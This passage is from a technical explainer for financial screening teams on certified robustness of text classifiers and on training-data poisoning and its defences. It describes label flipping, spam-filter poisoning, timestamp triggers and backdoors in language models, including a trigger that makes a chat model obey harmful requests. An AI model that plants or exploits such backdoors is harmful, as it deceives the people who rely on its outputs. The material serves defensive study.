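With two classes, the decision cannot change as long as this lower bound is above 1/2. For *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.99, the bound is 0.521 after six substitutions and 0.468 after seven, so the radius is 6. Insertions and deletions do no more damage than substitutions, and RS-Del's proof gives the same bound for any mix of the three. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to more than two classes. Its formula uses the shares of the top two classes, and it also gives a radius of 6 in this two-class example.

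The deletion rate limits the radius. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius can't exceed 6 edits at 90% deletion, 13 at 95%, 22 at 97% or 68 at 99%. On one malware dataset, the median radii in RS-Del, measured in bytes, equalled these limits, so most of the votes must have been close to unanimous.

At a confidence level of 95%, *m* may be too high for up to one text in 20. That is lax for a compliance control, but with the same votes, raising the level to 99.9% gives an *m* of about 0.988 and leaves the radius at 6.

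A team can also lower the voting threshold for flagging a text. If 20% of the votes are enough, a flagged text with *m* = 0.99 has a radius of 14 instead of 6. This causes more false alarms and gives texts that pass a much smaller radius. Huang and colleagues used such thresholds in malware detection to raise the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582 without losing accuracy.

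### Why names need something else

Deleting 90% of the words doesn't work for a three-word name, because 73% of the copies have no words left and another 24% have only one. A rate of 50% or below doesn't work either, because the formula then never gives a radius above zero.

A better proof would not fix this, because three substitutions can turn any three-word name into any other. If the radius were 3, every three-word name would get the same decision, whether or not the person is on a list.

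For names, a team can try every variant. If edits can use 26 letters and a space, "karim haddad" has 662 variants at one edit and roughly 200,000 at two, which matching software can score quickly. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) ran the same exhaustive check on longer texts to compare it with their own method. Short news items had up to 85,686 variants at one edit, and checking each item took 15 to 29 seconds.

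The team can test every spelling on its list of document-based variants rather than require an alert on all 662 variants, since some of those may be other people's names. If every spelling on the list raises an alert, the team has proved that the filter catches all of them, but it has not proved anything about spellings missing from the list.

### Deleting more from longer texts

Longer texts suit the method better, because a tenth of a long email may still show what it is about. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length. For a text of *n* words, its main version uses the larger of 90% and 1 − *k*/*n*, where *k* is the average number of words to keep. For film reviews *k* was 23, so a 230-word review loses 90% of its words and a 1,000-word review loses 97.7%. At a fixed rate of 97.7%, the ceiling on the radius would be 29.

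The proof becomes harder because inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length, which changes the deletion rate. The software therefore increases the radius one edit at a time and checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to that number of edits. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group.

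The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the mean certified radius in words. A wrong decision counts as a radius of zero. The ordinary classifier is RoBERTa, and the other columns use votes from the same model.

| Texts (average length in words) | Ordinary classifier | Fixed 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings (134) | 69.3% | 58.6%; 0.75 | 57.0%; 0.99 | 56.2%; 0.77 |
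| IMDB film reviews (231) | 93.5% | 88.3%; 2.35 | 88.0%; 2.86 | 88.1%; 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%; 5.03 | 97.7%; 6.25 | 96.9%; 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news (270) | 99.2% | 98.2%; 4.94 | 97.9%; 5.65 | 95.1%; 10.69 |

The vote barely lowers accuracy in spam filtering, probably because the signs of spam are spread throughout a message. A reviewer's exact rating can depend on a few words, so when a classifier predicts ratings, the vote lowers accuracy by 11 to 13 points and certifies decisions against less than one edit on average.

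Huang and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the number of different texts within the median certified radius. Each extra edit can fall anywhere in the text and introduce any word, so it multiplies this number by more than a million. Thirty orders of magnitude therefore amount to about five more edits, and nearly all of the additional texts are gibberish. The gain comes from AdaptDel+ on spam and unreliable news, while the median count hardly changed on film reviews.

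Making and certifying each decision takes 5,000 runs of the model. On a powerful graphics processor, the two adaptive versions needed 1.8 to 4.1 seconds per text, so 10,000 articles a day would take one processor 5 to 11 hours. A bank could afford that with a small model like RoBERTa, but 5,000 calls to a large language model per article would be very expensive.

### A certificate without sampling

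Another kind of proof uses the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much one edit can change the classifier's score. The toy news classifier gave the bribery article a score of 2.5 and flags anything above zero. If no word has a weight below −0.6, each added word lowers the score by at most 0.6, so adding up to four words cannot change the decision. This agrees with the earlier finding that the fifth gets the article through. But replacing "bribery" with "orchestra" lowers the score by 2.6, enough to let the article pass, so the radius for substitutions is zero.

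Abad Rocamora and colleagues worked out such a limit for small convolutional networks, which are neural networks that look at short stretches of text, here character by character. They calculated how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplied the results. The radius is the winning class's lead over the runner-up divided by this product, rounded down. Computing it takes one run of the classifier and involves no randomness.

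Normal training produces constants that are far too large. On short film-review sentences, one network was 89.0% accurate but had a constant of 2,850, so none of its decisions had a certificate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its own limit during training, which keeps the overall constant at or below 1. Accuracy fell to 62.8%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer. Another training method certified 55.7% of the decisions, but only because the network's output barely changed with the text.

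The method did much better on long fake-news articles. One version classified 98.0% of unaltered text correctly, and 91.3% of its decisions were both correct and certified against any one-character edit. For two edits, the share was 75.3%. This certified accuracy was measured on only 50 articles.

The method doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind BERT, RoBERTa and today's large language models. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still describes it as a first step in applying this kind of proof to language.

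### Guarantees for word substitutions

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a vote to large language models available only through an interface. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. Software then makes 1,000 copies with some words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and keeps the largest group. The model under test classifies each copy in that group, and its answers count as the votes. The radius counts only substitutions, so the guarantee does not cover an attack that inserts even one word.

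With ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, the average radius was 1.58 words for film-review sentences and 3.51 for short news items. Making the copies and collecting the votes was about 6.8 times faster than with an earlier method that used a language model to write the replacement words.

These radii are closer to estimates than to proofs. Calculating a radius requires knowing how strongly the vote depends on the words the attacker changes. Wang and colleagues approximate this from the overall vote by assuming that the model votes much the same way whether or not those words are visible. An attacker would pick words for which this assumption is false. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and one edit to the full text could change which words the language model keeps.

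*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) instead lets the attacker replace every word in a text, but only with near-synonyms from a fixed list. It reports a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset, using older types of network. A bank would have to trust that the attacker keeps to the list. The list comes from a word embedding, so it is no use for names.

Three of the methods have results for AG News, a collection of news items that classifiers sort by topic. The items average 38 words.

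| Method | Edits covered | Accuracy on unaltered text | Guarantee | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | None | 94.8% | None | 1 |
| CERT-ED, 80% deletion | Any word edits | 93.3% | Median radius of 2 | 5,000 |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Any character edits | 74.8% | 38.8% certified for 1 edit, 13.9% for 2 | 1 |
| CluCERT | Word substitutions | 84.3% | Average radius of 3.51, if its assumptions hold | Up to 1,000 |

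CluCERT's accuracy and radius come from slightly different systems, because the accuracy is for another model, Vicuna. CERT-ED has the strongest guarantee of the three. A radius of two words covers every one-character edit, including an inserted space. The Lipschitz method took about a hundredth of a second per text, but its proofs are loose. An exhaustive check found that 62.1% of its decisions were correct and safe against any one-character edit, but the method failed to certify more than a third of those.

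### How much a small radius is worth

The earlier rewrite of "Prosecutors indicted the contractor for bribery" takes 12 word edits, about as many as AdaptDel+ certifies on average for an entire spam email. An attacker who rewrites a whole article makes far more edits than the certified radius allows, as did the spammers who added 100 words to a message. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for meaning.

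A certificate doesn't make a decision correct. If the vote wrongly lets an article through with a radius of 6, it also lets through every article within six edits of that one. A large radius can even force errors. "The court convicted Haddad" and "The court acquitted Haddad" differ by one word, so a certificate of radius 1 on either sentence means that both get the same decision. RS-Del contains a similar example, with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". In adverse-news screening, one word can reverse the right disposition, so a bank may not always want a classifier whose decision no single word can change.

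Voting seems to help beyond the certified radius. Huang and colleagues ran TextFooler, the word-substitution attack, on 200 texts from each of three datasets. On spam emails, it cut AdaptDel's accuracy from 96.0% to 94.0%, while an adversarially trained classifier fell from 97.0% to 51.0%. On film reviews, AdaptDel fell from 86.0% to 48.5%, so the protection depends heavily on the kind of text. TextFooler also wasn't designed to defeat voting, and an adaptive attack might do better.

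Long screening inputs are most likely to benefit from these proofs when the evidence is spread throughout and the attacker can change only a few words. Bulk email is a reasonable candidate, as is a contract that mostly follows a standard form. A web page that the customer writes is a poor candidate because the customer can rewrite all of it. Payment references and short messages are also poor candidates because they have too few words to delete.

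A team could also use the radius to decide which emails to review. Suppose a spammer takes an email that the vote would flag and changes three words so that it passes. The altered email can't have a true radius of 3 or more, because then the original would have passed too. If analysts review every passed email with a certified radius below 3, they will see every such evasion using up to three edits, apart from rare sampling errors. They will also see innocent emails with close votes, and the team should count how many of these the rule would select from its own past messages before adopting it.

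## How poisoned training data changes a text classifier

An attacker can poison a text classifier by putting false labels into the training set, supplying correctly labeled examples that mislead the classifier, planting a hidden trigger, or tampering with a pretrained model or public dataset before the victim downloads it.

### How a word's score moves

Some classifiers learn by counting words. For adverse news, let *a* be the share of adverse training articles that contain a word, and *c* the share of clean ones. The word's adverse score is

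*a* / (*a* + *c*)

Suppose a word occurs in 10 of 1,000 adverse articles and 100 of 1,000 clean ones. Its score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or 0.09, so the classifier treats it as a sign of harmless news. An attacker then gets 100 more articles containing the word into the training set, all labelled adverse. The word now occurs in 110 of 1,100 adverse articles, so its score rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10), or 0.50, and the classifier no longer treats it as evidence for either label.

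An attacker needs fewer poisoned articles to change the score of a rarer word. If the word had occurred in one adverse and ten clean articles, ten poisoned articles would have raised its score from 0.09 to 0.52. Many names of people and companies are that rare.

An attacker who wants the classifier to miss adverse articles can use the same arithmetic to lower a word's score. If "bribery" occurs in 100 of the adverse articles and 10 of the clean ones, it scores 0.91. Adding 100 articles that contain the word and are labeled "clean" lowers the score to 0.50.

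### False labels

Label flipping changes only the labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, defines it for two classes coded 0 and 1 as changing a label *y* to 1 − *y*. Each flip removes an example from one class and adds it to the other, so it does more damage than adding an example. Flipping 48 of the adverse articles that mention "bribery" lowers the word's score to 0.50.

The effect of flipping labels depends heavily on which ones the attacker chooses. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that carefully selected flips of 5% of the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable. An attacker may also want to change the classifier's decision on only one future case. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied how much label poisoning a single decision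 can withstand. They proved that computing this exactly is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large dataset. Their method finds lower and upper bounds instead.

A test of overall accuracy can miss label flipping when the target class is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound. Flipping 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training set, made the classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 0.5% figure understates the attack, because trucks were only about 3% of the data and the flips affected roughly a sixth of them. The unchanged accuracy is a little odd, because misclassifying nearly every truck should have lowered it by up to 2.9 points, depending on how many the clean classifier had recognised. Variation between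 training runs may have hidden the drop.

If a class makes up a share β of the test cases, misclassifying every case in that class lowers accuracy by at most β. For example, if 1% of alerts deserve escalation, a classifier that clears every alert is still 99% accurate.

### True labels on chosen examples

An attacker who can't change the training labels can still supply some of the data that the defender labels. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this to SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). SpamBayes was one of the filters that Wittel and Wu had tried to evade with added words. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on its incoming mail. The attacker could write any message body, but the messages were always correctly labelled as spam in training.

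SpamBayes scores each word by the formula above, with spam in place of adverse news, and adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen. It then combines the scores of the most informative words, up to 150, into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

In the dictionary attack, each message contained a long list of ordinary words. After the filter was trained on these messages as spam, it was more likely to flag legitimate mail that used the same words. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When the list held the 90,000 most common words from online discussions, about 100 attack messages, 1% of the total, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues considered the filter unusable at that point. The spammer benefits if users switch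 the filter off, because they then see all the spam.

The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so even a crude length check would have detected this version.

The focused attack aimed to keep one expected email out of the inbox, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words that the email would probably use. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, with a clean training set of 5,000 messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of the target email's words changed the email's classification 60% of the time, and a well-informed attacker kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time. These tests used 300 attack messages, which they describe as 16% of the training set, although 300 is 6% of 5,000. With 100 attack messages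 and half the words known, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

Both attacks cause false alarms. To cause misses by poisoning the training data, an attacker would need the filter to train on the attacker's messages as legitimate ones. Nelson and colleagues excluded that case from their experiments but expected it to allow more powerful attacks.

### Attacks on live systems

Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. At least four large attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is a form of label flipping in which the attackers use the labels Gmail asks its users to provide. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed what Gmail let through.

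Attackers also use feedback against legitimate users. In 2017, a group from the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in app stores, and a black-market post discussed how to use Google's systems against a competitor. The ratings may not have been used to train a classifier, but a platform that trains on users' reports could learn to flag the people whom an organised group reports most.

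Kaspersky, a security company, measured how much poisoned data an attack on its own product would need. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes the experiment on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails for a second check. The network uses technical headers, such as a message's identification code and the name of the sender's mail program. The wider anti-spam system automatically labels its training data.

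The imagined attacker wanted the network to quarantine a rival company's emails. They would send obvious spam with headers that imitated the rival's. The anti-spam system would correctly label it as spam, and the network would learn to associate those headers with spam. The network became strongly biased towards quarantining the rival's real emails only when more than 5% of the training data was poisoned. In a training set of 100 million emails, that is over 5 million messages, which monitoring would probably detect.

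The attack needed far fewer poisoned messages when the forged headers also contained a timestamp matching the new model's release date. In that case 0.1% was enough, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million. In another version, the timestamp was a year in the future, and testing showed nothing unusual. A trial release to a few clients wouldn't have revealed the attack either, because the trigger date had not yet come.

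Precision (the share of spam verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of spam that the model catches) hardly changed in any of these experiments. The test data contained the same share of poison as the training data, as it would if both came from the same stream of mail. A model that classified the forged messages as spam was therefore scored as correct. DeepQuarantine doesn't use the text of a message, so the percentages may not carry over to news articles, but the problem with the test data would affect any classifier whose training and test labels come from the same source.

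### Backdoors

The timestamp in Kaspersky's experiment was a trigger. In the formal definition, *f* is the trained classifier, *x* is a text whose correct label is *y*, and τ(*x*) is the same text with the trigger added. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, define a backdoor as training that produces

*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(τ(*x*)) = *ŷ*

where *ŷ* is the label the attacker has chosen. The trigger can be a rare word, a short sentence, a sentence structure or a style of writing, such as that of the Bible.

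No real backdoor works every time, so researchers report two rates. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test texts that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of texts from other classes that it assigns to the attacker's target class, *ŷ*, when they contain the trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives formulas for both.

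Suppose an attacker adds a made-up word to enough training articles labelled "clean" that the toy news classifier gives the word a weight of −3.0. Adding the word to the bribery article then lowers its score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the article passes. An ordinary accuracy test, however large, can't reveal this unless a test article happens to contain the word, because the weight affects only the scores of articles that contain it.

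*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with label flipping on images of digits and clothing. Label flipping noticeably reduced ordinary performance. Backdoors succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time and never lowered accuracy by more than 3.3 points.

Results for text vary much more. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger against BERT, using film reviews, offensive posts and news items. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on three language models that developers commonly adapt to classify Hindi text. In both studies the attacker also falsified the labels of the poisoned texts, whereas Kirci and Gursoy kept the labels correct.

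| Study | Poisoned share | Labels of poisoned texts | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% | False | 93.3% on average | 91.9% on average |
| Layek and colleagues | 10% | False | 29% to 99% | 54% to 99% |
| Kirci and Gursoy, random texts | 2% | True | 42.2% on average | 80% to 94% in most runs |
| Kirci and Gursoy, hardest texts | 2% | True | 67.7% on average | 80% to 94% in most runs |

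The poisoned shares in the first two rows fall in the range that was uncommon in Grosse and colleagues' survey.

In the Hindi study, the attack success rate was only 29% to 43% on toxic-comment classification, the task closest to content screening. One backdoored model was only 54% accurate on clean text, which any test would have caught. Three pairs of results for different models or attacks are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so the individual figures may be unreliable.

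Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant because the poisoned texts already fit their labels, so the classifier can usually predict the labels without relying on the trigger. Kirci and Gursoy therefore used a surrogate model to find the texts that fit their labels worst, and put the trigger in those, where it predicts the label better than the words do. The gain from choosing texts this way is probably smaller than the table shows. In one run with randomly chosen texts, for example, the classifier ended with 49.9% accuracy on a two-class task, so it had learned nothing, and its zero attack success rate is weak evidence about the attack.

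### Does the share or the number matter?

Researchers usually report poisoned data as a percentage of the training set, which implies that an attacker needs more of it as the set grows. This is true for an ordinary word. In the earlier example, 100 poisoned articles raised a word's score from 0.09 to 0.50. With ten times as many unpoisoned articles in each class, the same 100 would raise it only to 0.17.

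A trigger behaves differently because no honest article contains it. The adjustment that SpamBayes makes for rare words shows why:

adjusted score = (*k* × *u* + *N* × *P*) / (*k* + *N*)

*P* is the word's unadjusted score, *N* is the number of training texts that contain the word, *u* is the score the filter assumes for an unknown word, and *k* sets how much evidence it takes to move the score away from *u*. Suppose *u* is 0.5, *k* is 1, and a trigger occurs only in ten poisoned articles labelled "clean". Then *P* is 0, *N* is 10, and the adjusted score is 0.5/11, or about 0.045. The calculation doesn't include the number of honest articles, so the score is the same whether there are a thousand or a million.

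A much larger experiment found the same pattern in language models. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on amounts of text proportional to each model's size. Some of the training documents contained a trigger followed by random text, which was intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

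The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. It failed with 100. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned an existing chat model on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

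Adding correctly labelled data can strengthen a poisoning attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled 9.8% of new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In the first training set, either the patch or the shape of the digits could predict the false label. The added pictures showed the same digits with their correct labels, so only the patch still predicted "7". A defender who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone may therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

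For general damage, the poisoned share of the training data still seems to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of language models without trying to plant a trigger. Quality on clean text fell by roughly *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Each poisoned model had the same amount of training text as the clean model it was compared with, so the result alone doesn't rule out an effect of the number of poisoned texts. But it fits the word-count example, in which clean articles dilute the poisoned ones.

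The figure of 250 documents does not apply directly to screening classifiers. Kirci and Gursoy's Bible-style trigger succeeded almost every time on long film reviews when 1% to 2% of the training reviews (225 to 450) were poisoned. On short comments, it succeeded about 60% of the time when 10% of the training comments (about 770) were poisoned. The number needed evidently depends on the task and the trigger, but each training set had a fixed size, so these tests can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning result is the closest to screening, since developers often build text classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained model, but their model wrote answers instead of choosing labels. The reason behind the result should apply to screening better than the number does, so a bank shouldn't assume that a million honest records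 will outweigh a few dozen that share a pattern found nowhere else.

### Models and data that arrive poisoned

Getting poisoned data into the training set may be harder than producing enough of it, as Anthropic points out in its own account of the October 2025 study. Public models and datasets are one route for attackers. Layek and colleagues describe attackers who train a backdoored model and upload it to a public repository, where others adopt it. Zhang and colleagues consider a victim who downloads a poisoned dataset and trains a model on it.

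A poisoned model that a bank downloads already links the trigger to the attacker's label. Fine-tuning reduces the model's errors on the bank's own examples. None of those contain the trigger, so they don't directly correct the link, though it may still fade. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and that those planted in the first stage of training did not survive the later stages. They also cite an earlier study in which backdoors did survive, particularly in larger models. These findings concern language models that write text, and they give a bank no good reason to rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

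Outsiders can poison training data more directly through public datasets. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) considers an attacker who puts a trigger in every function of their own software project. If one widely used code dataset includes the project, there is a 50% chance that the dataset will contain at least 20 poisoned examples. The paper also reports that backdoors remain a serious threat when less than 0.1% of the training data is poisoned.

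### When dispositions become labels

A bank that trains on its own dispositions lets its analysts, and indirectly its customers, create training data. Automation makes it easier for customers to influence that data. Suppose a language model does the level-1 review and the bank stores its decisions as labels, as Kaspersky did with its system's verdicts. A customer who gets past the model once also adds a false "cleared" label to the next training set. If enough customers use the same trick, the next classifier learns to treat it as a sign of innocence. The same happens without any review if the bank labels every case that raised no alert as clean.

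Honest mistakes usually produce far more false labels than attacks do. Suppose a bank has 100,000 dispositions and tired analysts got 2% of them wrong, leaving 2,000 false labels spread over all kinds of cases. One trading company accounts for 40 of the alerts, and 30 of those deserve escalation. If the classifier learns the average label, as in the earlier toy monitor, the company's score should be 0.75. Wrongly clearing 2% of the 30 lowers the score to about 0.74. A corrupt analyst who clears 20 of the 30 falsifies only 0.02% of the bank's labels but lowers the score to 0.25. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the company's payments stop raising alerts.

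Honest labeling errors can be as concentrated as deliberate ones. If a manager tells analysts to treat a birth year that is off by one as proof of a different person, they will all clear alerts with that discrepancy, and the classifier will learn the mistake as thoroughly as it would if an attacker had planted the labels. The labels look the same in both cases, and the bank has to correct them whatever the motive. It can do so before it knows what the motive was.

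Evidence of motive has to come from outside the training set. An attack is more likely if one analyst cleared cases that colleagues escalated, if the cleared customers are connected to each other, or if the clearances began shortly before a retraining date. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, an analyst who reads Turkish may receive all the Turkish names, and will then differ from colleagues and clear related customers.

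## Finding and removing poisoned training data

Data sanitization, the cleaning of training data, takes six steps. The team records where each example and label came from, limits how much data any one source can contribute, screens for suspect records, has people review or relabel the suspects, retrains the classifier, and compares the new version with the old one. Most of the research is about screening, which is the hardest step because every filter relies on an assumption about how poisoned data differs from clean data.

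### Records of origin and contribution caps

A bank should store, for every training record, who supplied the input, who or what assigned the label, when, and under which version of the policy. It should keep analysts' dispositions separate from a language model's decisions, and mark cases that raised no alert as "no alert" instead of "cleared". If an analyst turns out to be corrupt, the team can use this history to pull that person's dispositions and have colleagues redo them, instead of having to doubt every label in the set. The history can't show that a record is poisoned.

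In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) identify anonymous and unverified sources as an entry point for poisoned data in large image collections, and propose a detector that checks the images before training. A bank handles far fewer records, so it can also hold back outside records of unknown origin until someone has reviewed them.

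A contribution cap limits the damage from a source that nobody suspects. In the earlier toy monitor, three extra "cleared" labels were enough to stop a trading company's payments from raising alerts. If each analyst could add at most two labels per company to a training set, one corrupt analyst could lower the score only to 0.5, which still raises an alert. Two corrupt analysts could still add the three labels between them. The cap would also discard honest work if the only analyst who reads Turkish handles all the Turkish names, so a colleague should check the extra labels before the team drops them.

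For news articles, the cap could apply to each publisher. If the 100 poisoned articles in the word-count example all came from one website and the cap was ten, the word's adverse score would reach only 0.17 instead of 0.50. An attacker with ten websites could still get all 100 articles in, so the team should count sites or accounts with a common owner as one source. Caps are much less effective against backdoors, because a handful of poisoned articles can be enough to plant a trigger.

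### Rejecting records that harm accuracy

A direct way to screen a record is to train the classifier with and without it and see whether the record makes performance worse. Nelson and colleagues tried this method, which they called Reject On Negative Impact, on SpamBayes. For each incoming message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trained the filter on the 20 and then on the 20 plus the new message, and counted the extra mistakes on the test messages. They averaged the results over five random draws.

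The method caught every message from the dictionary attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on an attack message reduced the filter's correct decisions on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced them by more than 4.4. The training sets had to be tiny for this to work, because the effect of a single message is visible in a set of 20 but usually not in a set of 10,000.

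The method works only if the damage shows up in the test messages. It failed against the focused attack because the targeted message had not arrived yet and so could not be among them. A backdoor should also escape detection, since the test messages would not reveal its damage either.

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusting the filter's thresholds. They trained the filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds for "spam" and "unsure". Under the dictionary attack, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam. But even when only 1% of the messages were poisoned, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would still have had to sort the spam themselves.

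### Distance from trusted examples

Other filters use the content of the record itself. The simplest computes the average position of each class in the feature space and removes the records farthest from it, on the assumption that poison must be unusual to have an effect. But the average includes the poisoned records, which can shift it, so it is safer to measure distance from a trusted set, a small and closely guarded collection of correctly labelled cases.

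Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add a few confirmed poisoned examples to the trusted set. Their program converts each image into a list of numbers and measures its similarity *s* to every verified example. It then estimates the chance that the image is poisoned:

(sum of e^(τ*s*) over the verified poisoned examples) / (sum of e^(τ*s*) over all verified examples)

The constant τ sets how much more weight the closest examples get. Suppose τ is 10, and a record has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.7 to each of two clean ones. The estimate is e⁹/(e⁹ + 2e⁷), or 0.79. The program removes every record with an estimate of 0.5 or above.

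In the main test, 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned but correctly labelled, and the verified set held 20 clean images (two from each class) and two poisoned ones. For each of three attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It was less effective on a larger collection with 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250, but this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoors, it cut success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%.

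Han and colleagues' method requires someone to find the first two poisoned examples, and they cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of altered images whose labels were correct. The method has only been shown to work on images. A bank that has already caught one corrupt analyst or one planted article is in a much better position, because it can search for similar records.

### Disagreement with neighbours

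A neighbour filter compares each record's label with the labels of the most similar records, and flags the record if most differ. This works only if most labels in a neighbourhood are right, which is a reasonable assumption for scattered mistakes but not for a concentrated attack. In the earlier example, the corrupt analyst wrongly cleared 20 of the trading company's alerts. That left the training set with 30 "cleared" labels and only 10 "escalated" ones for similar payments, so a neighbour filter would flag the 10 correct escalations.

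In Han and colleagues' tests, a neighbour filter called Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisoned images, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were clean. But no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time after filtering. A filter can therefore sometimes stop an attack without finding most of the poison.

### Traces inside the model and in the text

A neural network turns each input into internal numbers, called activations, before it assigns a label. Activation clustering splits each class's activations into two groups and flags the smaller one, on the assumption that the network processes poisoned records differently from clean ones with the same label. Han and colleagues found that activation clustering cut one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 4% but left three others at 89% to 94%. A newer method, FLARE, combines activations from every layer. It cut all four success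 rates to 10% or less, but removed so much clean data that the classifier's accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

Layek and colleagues filter training data for Hindi classifiers by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their filter, part of the BhashaGuard framework, removes any training text with a higher perplexity than 95% of the texts in a clean sample. This assumes that inserting a trigger makes a text less natural.

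Perplexity filtering reduced the attacks but did not stop them. Of three language models, Gemma-2B worked best against rare-word triggers and LLaMA-2 worked best against added sentences. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which model to choose, and with the wrong one, added-sentence attacks still succeeded up to 42% of the time. It is a little surprising that the filter worked this well, since the word triggers had raised perplexity by only 0.57 on average.

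### How the model behaves in training

A trigger is an easy shortcut, so a network usually learns poisoned examples early and predicts their labels with high confidence. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) uses this pattern to choose which data to keep. The method measures the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to each class. A prediction of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06, and one of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67.

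After a warm-up, the program makes 40 more passes through the data. In each pass it trains on everything and then partly "unlearns" the examples the model is uncertain about, which keeps the model uncertain about them and widens the gap between them and the poisoned examples. It rescales each example's entropy to between 0 and 1 and adds it to that example's total. At the end, it trains a new model from scratch on the examples with the highest totals. In the main image tests, it kept a little over half of the data, and at most 0.54% of that was poisoned.

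Zhao and Wressnegger also tested the method on film-review sentences, with the rare word "cf" as the trigger in 5% of the training texts. They report that the defence remained effective but slightly reduced accuracy when the classifier had to choose among five ratings instead of two. In a separate comparison using another study's poisoning settings, a word trigger still succeeded 4.9% of the time and a sentence-structure trigger 12.7%.

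This approach has an advantage for screening because it keeps the difficult examples that an outlier filter tends to delete. But it is a poor choice against label flipping, because scattered false labels are also difficult to learn, and the program would probably keep them as informative examples.

### Repairing a model by guessing the trigger

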